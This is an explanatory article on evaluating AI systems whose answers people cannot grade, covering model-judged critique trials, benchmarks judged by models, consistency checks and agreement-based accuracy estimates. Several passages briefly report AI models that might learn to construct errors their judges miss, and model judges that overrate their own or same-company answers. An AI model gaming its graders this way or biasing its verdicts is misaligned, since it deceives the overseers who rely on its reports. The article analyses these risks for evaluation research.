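| The question's author accepted the answer | 1,201 |
| The model judges upheld an objection | 566 |
| The model judges rejected an objection | 10 |
| The objection went to people | 44 |

The rows add up to 1,899, so the published counts contain a small error.

The human judges had a master's degree or PhD in mathematics or computer science. They could use any tool, including language models, and could skip questions outside their competence. They ruled on 61 claims in the main trial, 17 of them about the questions and their authors' answers, and on another 125 in earlier rounds. The labelling took about 90 hours, or about half an hour per claim if that covers all 186 claims. At that rate, grading all 1,819 answers would have taken about 900 hours, and grading a whole answer probably takes longer than ruling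 on one claim.

The team converted wins and losses into ratings with a formula similar to the one used for chess players. It then compared the resulting ranking of the models with their rankings on three mathematics contests from 2025. The rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, were 0.85 for AIME, 0.83 for BRUMO and 0.82 for HMMT. On questions left out of the calculation, the ratings correctly predicted 92% of the results, while always predicting that the answer survives was correct for 65%.

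These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The four strongest models scored above 80% on every contest, and the other four scored below 28%. A method that separated these two groups correctly but ranked the models within each group at random would get an average correlation of 0.76. The trial therefore mainly shows that the method can distinguish GPT-5.2 from GPT-3.5, which almost any mathematics test can do.

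The trial provides little evidence about which of the strongest models is best. Their answers survived criticism in 889 of 908 attempts, and 15 of the 19 failures were on questions by GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 may have written harder questions or been better at finding errors. The results don't show which, because only the model that wrote a question criticized the other models' answers to it. Having every model criticize every answer would help. If other critics found the same errors in answers to GPT-5.2's questions but few in answers to other models' questions, harder questions would be the more likely explanation.

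Replacing the human judges with weak models, including GPT-3.5, barely changed the ranking (correlations of at least 0.98), but the humans had decided only about 2% of the results.

### What surviving criticism proves

Two-thirds of the answers in the trial counted as correct because one model had no objection to them. How many of these were wrong depends on how often critics miss an error and on how many answers were wrong to begin with. If correct answers always survive, the share of surviving answers that are wrong is

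$$\frac{w(1-d)}{w(1-d)+(1-w)}$$

where *w* is the share of all answers that are wrong and *d* is the share of wrong answers that the critics catch.

Suppose the critics catch 80% of wrong answers. If 10% of all answers are wrong, only about 2% of the answers they let through are wrong. If 90% are wrong, as might happen on very hard questions, that figure rises to 64%. The same critics can therefore be reliable on an easy benchmark but unreliable on a hard one. The share they catch, *d*, would probably fall as well, because errors in harder work are harder to find.

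Adding critics helps only if they catch different errors. Five critics that each catch half of all errors independently would together miss about 3%. If all five catch the same half, they miss 50%, and adding more critics of the same kind doesn't reduce that. Models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistake about a theorem, and neither the critics nor the model judges would then flag an answer that relied on that mistake.

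The method also rewards errors that are hard to find, because an answer whose mistakes critics overlook gets the same score as a correct one. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems might learn to construct errors that their judges miss.

If one system were far ahead of all the others, it would rank first, but nobody could tell by how much. The other models' questions would be too easy for it, and those models might not understand its answers well enough to criticize them. Its own questions might be hard enough, but it doesn't answer those.

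None of this shows that the trial's results are wrong, and mathematicians could check them with fairly little work by grading a random sample of the 1,201 accepted answers. If they found no errors in 100, the true error rate would probably be below 3%. But because people can still grade these answers, the trial doesn't test the method in the situation it is meant for, where people can rule on an objection but can't grade the answer.

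### Unanswered questions from Stack Exchange

Questions written by models may have little to do with what people want to know. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses unanswered questions that people had posted on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The questions include whether the plane can be divided into two parts so that every disc of radius 1 lies half in each, when the first overland road from Sweden to Finland was built, and what the title of a half-remembered science fiction story is.

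The team started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites and kept the 33,916 that met rules about age, views and votes, including a minimum age of two years. AI models then removed questions that seemed vague, subjective or too easy, which left 7,685, and people chose the final 500. More than 300 are about mathematics. Some may be unanswered only because few people tried. While preparing the benchmark, the team solved one question, and a Stack Exchange user solved another.

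Since there is no answer key, a model screens the answers before people see them. It first guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the real question. Next it looks for factual and logical errors, and finally it judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It runs each check three times and rejects the answer if it fails even once.

Nie and colleagues tested the screening on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions with known answers. About 65 of the answers were correct. With OpenAI's o3 as the screening model, 31% of the answers that passed were correct, and the screening rejected about two-thirds of the correct ones. The strictest version, which required both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to approve an answer, passed 40 answers, 16 of them correct. It judged 85% of the answers correctly, slightly below the 87% that would result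 from rejecting every answer.

Stronger models should make better validators, but *UQ*'s evidence that checking is easier than answering is less convincing than it looks. On these questions, o3 answered about 20% correctly and judged other models' answers correctly 65% of the time. These figures can't be compared directly, because random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no judgments right, whereas answering requires the model to produce the answer itself.

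The team also tried screening whole answers with a debate among three models. Of the answers that passed, 25% were correct, and 35% of all the correct answers passed. When the team instead asked o3 for five separate verdicts and took the majority, 26% of the answers that passed were correct, and 57% of all the correct answers passed. This is one experiment with models from 2025, and it doesn't test debate over a single objection, where the judge has much less to assess.

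People then checked some of the answers that had passed. The table gives the results as of September 2025.

| Model | Passed screening, of 500 | Checked by people | Confirmed correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 | 46 | 4 |
| o3 | 44 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
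| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At least one model passed the screening on 144 questions. People checked answers to 91 of these and confirmed a correct answer to 10, or 11%. The true share is probably higher, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, so wrong answers were more likely to get a verdict. Across all 144 questions, the share could range from 7%, if no unchecked question had a correct answer, to 44%, if every one did.

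The same reasoning limits how much of o3-pro's 15% pass rate can reflect correct answers. Even if all 29 of its unchecked answers were right, only 33 of the 75 that passed would be correct, or 6.6% of the benchmark. The screening may also have rejected some correct answers, which nobody would then have checked.

Many of the wrong answers cited publications that don't exist, and the screening model couldn't search the web to check them. A newer model with web access would catch most of these, so this problem is easier to fix than failing to notice a subtle gap in a proof.

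The team's tests are also evidence against using model verdicts to rank other models. With simple prompts, models overrated their own answers and those of models from the same company. The ranking changed so much from one validator to another that o3, o4-mini, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came first at least once. The multi-stage screening with o3 greatly reduced the bias and produced the correct ranking, but the team knew this only because it had the answers. For the unsolved questions, *UQ* therefore ranks models by the number of solutions that people have confirmed, which is slower but gives a meaningful ranking.

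### Four models grade 82 open problems

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) uses AI models instead of humans to check solutions. It contains 82 open problems from research papers, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. Seven AI systems each submitted one solution per problem after working for up to 12 hours without internet access. Four models then graded each solution independently, without a reference solution.

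The judges had to list what a solution needed to establish, check the decisive steps and record any gaps without filling them in. They classified each solution as solved, partial or unsolved, and divided partial solutions into trivial, nontrivial and breakthrough. One problem asks whether the error in a formula for the entropy of ice-like networks vanishes as each point gains more connections, whatever the size of the network. Qwen3.8-Max proved this only for networks within a certain size limit, and Qwen, acting as judge, rated that partial. GPT-6 Astra gave a bound that doesn't depend on size, and all four judges accepted it as a solution.

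The table shows how many of the 82 problems each judge considered solved.

| System | Judge: GPT-5.6 Sol | Judge: Kimi K3 | Judge: GLM-5.3 | Judge: Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

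Astra's score of 14.0% is the average of its four results, equivalent to 11.5 problems. All four judges accepted eight of its solutions (10%), and at least one judge accepted 15 (18%). Astra comes first with every judge, but the order of the other systems depends on the judge.

All four judges also took part as solvers, so each graded its own work. GPT-5.6 Sol gave both OpenAI systems more "solved" verdicts than any other judge, and gave each of the other five systems fewer. OpenAI's systems received 73% of its "solved" verdicts, compared with 37% to 42% of the other judges'. This looks like the bias that Nie and colleagues found in older models. But GPT-5.6 Sol might also be the best judge, able to follow Astra's arguments and spot errors that the others missed. Experts could find out by reading the solutions on which it disagreed with the other three. Without its verdicts, Astra's average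 would fall to 12.6%.

Agreement among the judges is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. One of the physics problems involves counting patterns on one-sided surfaces, such as a Möbius strip. Kimi K3 wrote one program to count them and another to check the count by brute force. Both programs used the same incorrect convention, so their results matched, and only a separate mathematical identity exposed the error. Four judges could also agree because they share a mistake. Li and colleagues state that their results are model judgments, that the judges may share errors, and that independent experts still need to review the solutions.

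Astra's 14.0% on OpenProblemBench can't be compared directly with the 3% that a pre-release version scored on FrontierMath Erdős, because the two benchmarks define success differently. Success on the Erdős problems means that Lean's kernel checked every step of a proof, while success on OpenProblemBench means that a model read an argument and judged it convincing.

Even a small error rate among the judges would matter, because so few problems are solved. Suppose Astra had solved five of the 82 problems and the judges wrongly accepted 8% of its other answers. That would add about six false positives, for a total of about 11, close to the reported average. Nobody has measured the judges' error rate, so the true number of solved problems could be well below the reported one. It could also be higher, if the judges rejected correct arguments they didn't follow.

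The problems also differ by subject. Many of the mathematics problems are famous, including Goldbach's conjecture and the Collatz conjecture, while many of the physics problems ask for an extension of a particular recent result. With Qwen as judge, Astra solved 8 of the 36 physics problems but only 1 of the 46 mathematics problems, so a different mix of subjects would give a very different total.

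Ten of the problems, including Astra's eight, have a solution that all four judges accepted, and experts could sensibly start by reviewing these. If most of them are correct, the benchmark will have identified several new results without taking much of the experts' time, even if its percentages remain unreliable. Reviewers should also read some of the rejected solutions to check whether the judges missed correct answers.

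### Asking a superhuman system to write the test

The essay *Measuring ASI* proposes having the AI system test people instead of the reverse. The system would write questions that no expert could answer, even with existing tools and other AI models, but whose answers people could easily verify. For example, it might ask for a proof of an open conjecture. According to the essay, any system that can do this is obviously an artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning a system far more intelligent than any person.

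The original rules had a loophole that let a factoring task built from two large primes pass. In February 2026, the essay added a requirement that the system be able to solve its own test without the answer key. A reader suggested checking this by giving the questions to a different AI system or to a fresh copy of the same one.

The essay's author tried the original rules on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and both produced puzzles with hidden answers. Gemini's puzzle was to find a particular 20-word sentence from its initial letters, its Scrabble score and the sum of its characters' ASCII codes, the numbers that computers use to represent letters. Its answer key gave this sum as 14,048. But the sentence begins with a capital M, whose code is 77, and the key used 109, the code for a lowercase m. The correct sum is 14,016, so the sentence fails Gemini's own test. The miscounted letter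 is a good example of a witness, because it is enough to prove the error.

Claude listed ten words and asked for the rule that connected them. When it came to reveal the rule, the first word, "anchor", didn't fit, and Claude admitted that it couldn't serve as its own answer key.

A stronger system might do much better, but the proposal works only for answers that people can recognize as correct, so it can't be used to judge a fifty-page argument that nobody can follow. Its conclusion is also too strong, because a system that found a Hadamard matrix of order 668 by itself could pass by posing that problem, even if it had no other ability that people lack.

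## Detecting errors from contradictions and from imperfect human labels

If a system gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of these forecasts is wrong, because a team can't win the tournament without getting through the group stage. Anyone can see the error without knowing the team's true chances or waiting for the tournament.

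Human labels can also help measure accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. If two people often disagree, at least one of them is often wrong. Under certain assumptions, their rate of agreement shows how accurate they are and can show that a model is more accurate.

### What a consistency check is

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, define a check as a relation between questions that forces a relation between their correct answers:

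$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow Q(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

Here the *x*s are the questions and the *y*s are the correct answers. In the World Cup example, *P* is the fact that winning requires getting through the group, and *Q* is the rule that the probability of winning can't be higher than the probability of getting through the group. People must be able to verify both relations, but they don't need to know any of the answers.

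If *P* holds for the questions and the system's answers break *Q*, at least one answer is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. The violation rate therefore sets a minimum for the error rate. If 10% of non-overlapping pairs of answers break a rule, at least 5% of the answers are wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because two wrong answers may be consistent with each other.

### Chess positions

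Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Leela rates each position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win). No person can say whether a rating of 0.3 is right, but even a beginner can understand these four rules:

- **Mirroring.** If White and Black swap set-ups, the rating for the player to move should stay the same.
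- **Rotation and reflection.** On a board with no pawns and no castling, direction doesn't matter, so turning or reflecting the board should not change the rating.
- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change that player's prospects.
- **Recommended moves.** Playing the move that Leela considers best should leave its rating about the same.

The table shows how often two ratings that should have matched differed by more than the stated amount.

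| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The top row isn't directly comparable with the others. It uses randomly generated positions and records the largest difference among several versions of each board, which gives Leela more chances to fail.

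Large contradictions were rare but sometimes serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because White could now force checkmate.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find such cases. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that produce the largest contradictions, found differences above 0.75 in 0.08% to 0.2% of positions, compared with 0.01% under random sampling. Giving Leela eight times as much search per position made failures only 3 to 6.6 times rarer.

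These failures don't show that Leela is weak at chess. The team also found contradictions in Stockfish, another superhuman program, and concluded that a program's consistency doesn't necessarily match its performance by the usual measures. In chess, then, the checks are good at finding individual mistakes but can't replace games as a measure of strength.

### Forecasts and legal decisions

Fluri and colleagues wrote 380 sets of related forecasting questions for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

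| Check | What the answers must satisfy | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | A total or record can move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

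GPT-4 did better on every check, but improved least on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex checks may keep revealing errors as models improve. But the high rate of strong violations on Bayes' rule comes partly from the scoring. The score is the square root of the difference between the rule's two sides, so a gap of just over 4 percentage points counts as a strong violation. On the negation check, the gap must be more than 20 points.

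The team asked the models exactly the same question four times and found that chance variation in the answers accounted for less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations.

The team also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That rise is only five questions out of 104, so it is weak evidence of harm, but there is also no evidence here that improving on one check improves results on another.

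Legal decisions are harder still to grade, because even judges disagree about them. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They altered the records, for example by adding earlier crimes or changing a minor offence to a serious one. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it when the record was worse.

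They also tested a smaller language model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction. But when they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped. As in chess, a targeted search found far more errors than a random one.

### A bet that always loses

A contradiction between probabilities can be measured by how much money a forecaster would lose by betting on them. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 55% chance, and will trade at those odds. The forecaster will then pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens, and 55p for a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. An opponent sells the forecaster both for £1.15. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the forecaster gets £1 back and loses 15p whether or not the event happens.

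Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing AI systems with a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could produce all of them, if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. A search for the best Dutch book therefore covers every possible contradiction among the forecasts, not only the kinds a designer thought to check.

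Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence as the largest profit that an opponent can guarantee per unit of total stake:

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the stated probability of event *i*, *b*ᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against it), and *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The two £1 tickets make a total stake of £2, so the 15p profit counts as 0.075.

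This number can also be defined without betting, as the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, measured by the forecast that has to move furthest. Lowering both forecasts by 7.5 points, to 52.5% and 47.5%, makes them add up to 100%.

### Why passing proves little

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always passes the negation check, because 50% and 50% add up to 100%, but these forecasts contain no information about the world. Similarly, a system that refuses bail to every suspect always passes a check that a worse criminal record doesn't improve a suspect's chance of bail.

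*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten checks. By the paper's definitions, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of them. It fails the checks that multiply probabilities or add the probabilities of events that can't happen together. For example, the chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance of both, but this forecaster's answers give 25% for the product and 50% for the chance of both.

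Adding more checks would catch this forecaster but not every bad one. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. That forecast is absurd but coherent, so it passes any possible consistency check.

Conversely, an inconsistent forecaster can be useful. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to an event and 20% to its opposite, and the event happens. Their average Brier score (a squared-error measure where lower is better) is 0.025. A consistent forecaster who gave 50% to both would score 0.25.

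### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Consistency might still indicate accuracy in practice, if training that improves one usually improves the other. Paleka and colleagues tested this with forecasters built from eight language models, using 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 based on news articles. All the questions had known outcomes that came after the models' training data ended. The team compared each forecaster's Brier score with its total consistency violations, measured by a betting profit that penalizes contradictions more heavily near 0% and 100%.

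The correlation was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions, where a positive number means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate. The correlations between Brier scores and the models' error rates on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, were 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency therefore predicted forecasting skill only slightly better than an exam unrelated to forecasting.

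The individual checks varied widely in how well they tracked accuracy. The negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where models that contradicted themselves more were, if anything, more accurate. The two checks on conditional probabilities had the highest correlations, between 0.71 and 0.92. Both are among the three checks that the constant answer of 50% fails, so they may be better at exposing uninformative forecasts. But Paleka and colleagues compared ten checks using few forecasters, and chance often inflates the highest correlations in such a comparison.

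Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model saw a stock's last 60 daily returns and gave the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They asked 14 questions, each in a separate session, about each of 100 stock-date pairs. In one case, a model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, although the separate probabilities add up to 78.33%.

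The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making a typical set of Mistral's forecasts coherent would therefore require moving at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The ranking by coherence closely matched the ranking by Brier score, with a correlation of 0.91.

This is stronger evidence than the 2024 result, but it covers only one narrow task. Some of the models may also have seen the stock returns in training, which would distort their accuracy scores. The coherence scores are more precise than the Brier scores, clearly separating 101 of the 105 pairs of models compared with only 32, but they measure something other than accuracy.

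### How the questions affect the result

In experiments with GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the user felt optimistic or that the user's phone battery was at 70%, could make forecasts much less coherent. Asking all 14 questions in one prompt removed nearly all of the incoherence. A designer who wants to find contradictions should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, which is also how different users would ask them.

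*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result, with most models scoring very well on two checks of the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes of one event. If each model gave all of those probabilities in a single answer, it could easily make them consistent, which may explain the high scores.

The related questions also need checking, since a faulty pair can make a consistent system look inconsistent. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to write variants of real forecasting questions. The model wrote 404 sets of questions, each meant to cover every possible outcome exactly once, and another model rejected 35 of the sets (9%). People then read 50 of the accepted sets and found no errors, which makes an error rate above about 6% unlikely.

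### Removing contradictions without improving accuracy

Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, with access to news searches, on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the sum was off by about 22 percentage points, using a root-mean-square average, which gives large misses extra weight. The team then compared several ways to improve the forecasts. Negative numbers are improvements.

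| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in monotonicity violations |
|---|---|---|
| A small model trained to reconcile related forecasts | −9.3% | −83% |
| Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 | −6.6% | −53% |
| Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| A language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

Two methods removed every contradiction, but one improved accuracy only slightly and the other made it worse. The trained model was the most accurate but left some contradictions. It could read GPT-5.1's reasoning on all the related questions, and without that reasoning its improvement fell to 2.7%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from combining evidence.

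The forecasts of 60% and 55% show why removing a contradiction may help so little. Changing them to 52.5% and 47.5% always improves their average Brier score, but only by about 0.006. A benchmark normally scores only the original question. If the event happens, the score on that question worsens from 0.16 to 0.23, because the correction moved a good forecast towards a bad one.

Training can also improve a model's results on some consistency checks and worsen them on others. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained a small model to forecast events but did not target consistency in training. The model's consistency violations fell by 15% overall on a betting-based measure, but its negation violations rose by 46%.

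If developers trained a model to pass a benchmark's checks, the model's violation rate would be an even weaker measure of its accuracy. Consistency checks are therefore most useful for finding errors and for giving early warnings about long-range forecasts. A benchmark that ranks forecasters still needs some questions with known outcomes.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

When people label data, their disagreements contain information about how often they are wrong. In the simplest case, every question has two possible answers, and two people are equally accurate and make independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each has accuracy *a*, their rate of agreement is

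$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

If they agree 82% of the time, *a* is 90%, because 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. (An accuracy of 10% would also fit, so one must assume that people do better than chance.)

Now add a model with accuracy *m*, whose errors are independent of theirs. Its rate of agreement with either person is

$$0.9m + 0.1(1-m)$$

If the model agrees with each person 86% of the time, its accuracy *m* is 95%. Under these assumptions, we can infer without knowing any correct answers that the model is more accurate than the people, because it agrees with each of them more often than they agree with each other.

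The estimate needs a lot of data. With 100 questions, sampling error on the 86% alone is about 7 points in either direction, which becomes an error of 8.5 points in the model's estimated accuracy. With 10,000 questions, that error is less than one point.

### Bounds that need weaker assumptions

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) develops a more cautious method that doesn't require fully independent errors. The method calculates an upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower limit on the model's. If the model's lower limit is higher, the method certifies the model as superhuman, meaning only that it is more accurate than the average annotator.

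For the upper limit, Xu and colleagues assume that when one person is right, the others are at least as likely to be right as usual. Two people who are both right must agree, so their rate of agreement is at least the product of their accuracies. With equal accuracies, this gives

$$a \le \sqrt{\text{rate of agreement}}$$

If people agree 82% of the time, they are at most 90.6% accurate. With more people, the method uses the average agreement over all pairs. The resulting limit can be slightly too low if some people are more accurate than others, so Xu and colleagues also calculate a safer, higher one.

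The lower limit for the model is how often it agrees with the human label, usually a majority vote. This assumes that when the human label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. In the two-person example, the model's lower limit is 86%, below the people's 90.6%, so the method wouldn't certify the model. The weaker assumptions make the method less likely to identify a model that really is better.

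Xu and colleagues applied the method to published results on two language tasks. The first is classifying sentences from film reviews by how positive or negative they are, using either two or five categories. The second is deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Upper limit for people | Safer upper limit | Best model's lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
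| Film reviews, two categories | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| Film reviews, five categories | 66.0% | 79.0% | 59.1% |
| Sentence pairs | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% |

The best models passed on two of the three tests. The method's confidence was 62% for film reviews, which had 1,821 test sentences, and 99.99% for sentence pairs, which had 10,000. These figures account only for sampling error and assume that the rest of the method is correct, so 99.99% is not the probability that the model was better than people.

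### When people and models share mistakes

The simple calculation fails if some questions mislead almost everyone. Suppose 80% of the questions are ordinary and 20% are misleading. Each person is right 90% of the time on the ordinary questions and 10% of the time on the misleading ones, while the model is right 95% of the time on the ordinary questions and 5% of the time on the misleading ones.

Within each group of questions, the two people agree 82% of the time and the model agrees with each of them 86% of the time, the same rates as in the earlier example. But the people's true accuracy is now 74% instead of 90%, and the model's is 77% instead of 95%. No amount of extra data on agreement would reveal the difference.

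A model trained on people's labels is especially likely to share their mistakes, because training rewards it for repeating them. These shared mistakes can make even the cautious method fail. A model that gave the popular wrong answer to every misleading question and was right on 90% of the ordinary ones would have an accuracy of 72%, slightly below the average person's. But it would match the majority vote of a large group on 92% of the questions, above the people's upper limit of 90.6%, so the method would certify it as superhuman.

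Xu and colleagues checked their two assumptions on tasks with known answers, where people had to pick the most common colour or shape in a picture. Ten people labelled 100 pictures for each task, and both assumptions held. On the shape task, when the human label was wrong, the weaker of two models was right 57.9% of the time and the stronger 89.5%. Those percentages match 11 and 17 out of 19 pictures, which is a very small sample.

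These models also learned to recognize objects in computer-generated pictures and then counted them, so they could not have copied the annotators' mistakes. The language models in the main results were trained on labels from people doing the same tasks, and could have copied those people's mistakes. The evidence that the language models were superhuman is therefore much weaker than it appears from the confidence figures.

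Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of correct answers to test the assumptions. For medical scans, these could come from later diagnoses. The scans that people got wrong are the useful ones because they show whether the model repeats human mistakes. If people are wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 scans with known outcomes would include about 100 such cases.

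## Choosing a scale for the score

If a system scores 62% on a benchmark that no person can do, readers can't tell from the score alone whether that is impressive, even if the ground truth is sound. They used to be able to compare the score with a human baseline. Without one, the designer has to compare it with something else, such as a simple program, a perfect result, the best result so far or the scores of other AI systems, and these comparisons support different claims.

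### Chance and simple programs

On a test with a chance level of 25% and a ceiling of 94%, only the 69 points in between can reflect ability. A designer can rescale the score to show how much of that range the system covers:

$$s' = \frac{s-c}{u-c}$$

Here *s* is the raw score, *c* is the chance level and *u* is the ceiling. A raw score of 55% becomes 43% on this test. On a written-answer test with that ceiling and a chance level of zero, the same raw score becomes 59%.

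Beating chance is often easy, so a simple program is usually a more informative baseline. If the events in a forecasting benchmark happen 10% of the time, a forecaster who always predicts 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), while a one-line program that always predicts 10% gets 0.09. A system that scores 0.08 has 68% less error than the forecaster, but only 11% less than the program.

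A system that reliably beats a simple program must be using something the program doesn't use. The comparison doesn't show how much further a system could improve, and it means little if the designer chose a weak program. It is better to write several simple programs and compare systems with the best one.

### Measuring errors against perfect play

For a few tasks, the best possible result is known even though no person can achieve it. Computers have calculated the result of perfect play from every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings. Endgame tables store these results for more than 400 trillion positions.

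A tester can use them to measure a chess engine's error rate:

1. Take positions with seven or fewer pieces from real games, and discard those in which every legal move leads to the same result.
2. Turn off the engine's own access to the tables and ask it for a move in each position.
3. Look up the new position. The move is an error if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

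If one engine makes 20 errors in 10,000 positions and another makes 2, their error rates are 0.2% and 0.02%. Both might beat every grandmaster and draw nearly all their games against each other, but the tables would still show a tenfold difference. An engine that made no errors in 10,000 positions would probably have a true error rate below 0.03%.

The result applies only to endings. A game starts with 32 pieces, and an engine that plays endings almost perfectly may still misjudge a crowded board. The tables also score all drawing moves as equally good, whereas a strong player chooses the one most likely to lead the opponent into a mistake. The error rate therefore measures how close an engine comes to perfect play, which is not quite the same as how well it beats opponents who make mistakes.

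For some games, perfect play is known from the first move. In 2007 Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Their proof covers only the positions a player needs to secure the draw, so a tester can't use it to grade every move. Connect Four is small enough that a program can evaluate any position and grade whole games.

Many optimisation tasks have no known optimum, but mathematicians can often prove a limit that no solution can beat. If no route through 1,000 towns can be shorter than 10,000 km, then a route of 10,200 km is at most 2% longer than the best one. The gap may be smaller, because the best route may be longer than 10,000 km.

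### The best known result

When there is no useful bound, a designer can compare systems with the best result so far. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), for example, an AI agent has ten hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, to train a base model to do as well as possible on a particular test. The base model has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The benchmark compares the trained model's score with that of the official version, which the model's developer has already trained to follow instructions.

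In the March 2026 results, the best agent averaged 23.2% and the official models averaged 51.1%. Epoch AI points out that scores need not stop at 51.1%, because that is only what one set of developers achieved.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results, from November, for one base model, Qwen3-4B. The table shows a weighted average over seven tests. BFCL tests whether a model can call software functions correctly, and HealthBench tests answers to medical questions. The last column, calculated from the averages, shows how much of the gap between the untrained model and the official one each agent closed.

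| Agent's model | BFCL | HealthBench | Average | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained base model) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.9 | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.0 | 20.9 | 27.5 | 57% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0 | 34.9 | 30.3 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.0 | 32.6 | 30.8 | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5 | 27.5 | 36.5 | 79% |
| None (official model) | 84.0 | 29.6 | 44.8 | 100% |

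GPT-5.6 Sol scores below the official model on average but well above it on BFCL. The official score is a useful reference point, but the lead on BFCL doesn't mean the agent is better than the developer's staff at training models to call functions, because the two worked under different conditions. The agent could train for a single test, while the developer had to produce one model that does many things well. But the developer almost certainly had far more than the agent's ten hours on one chip.

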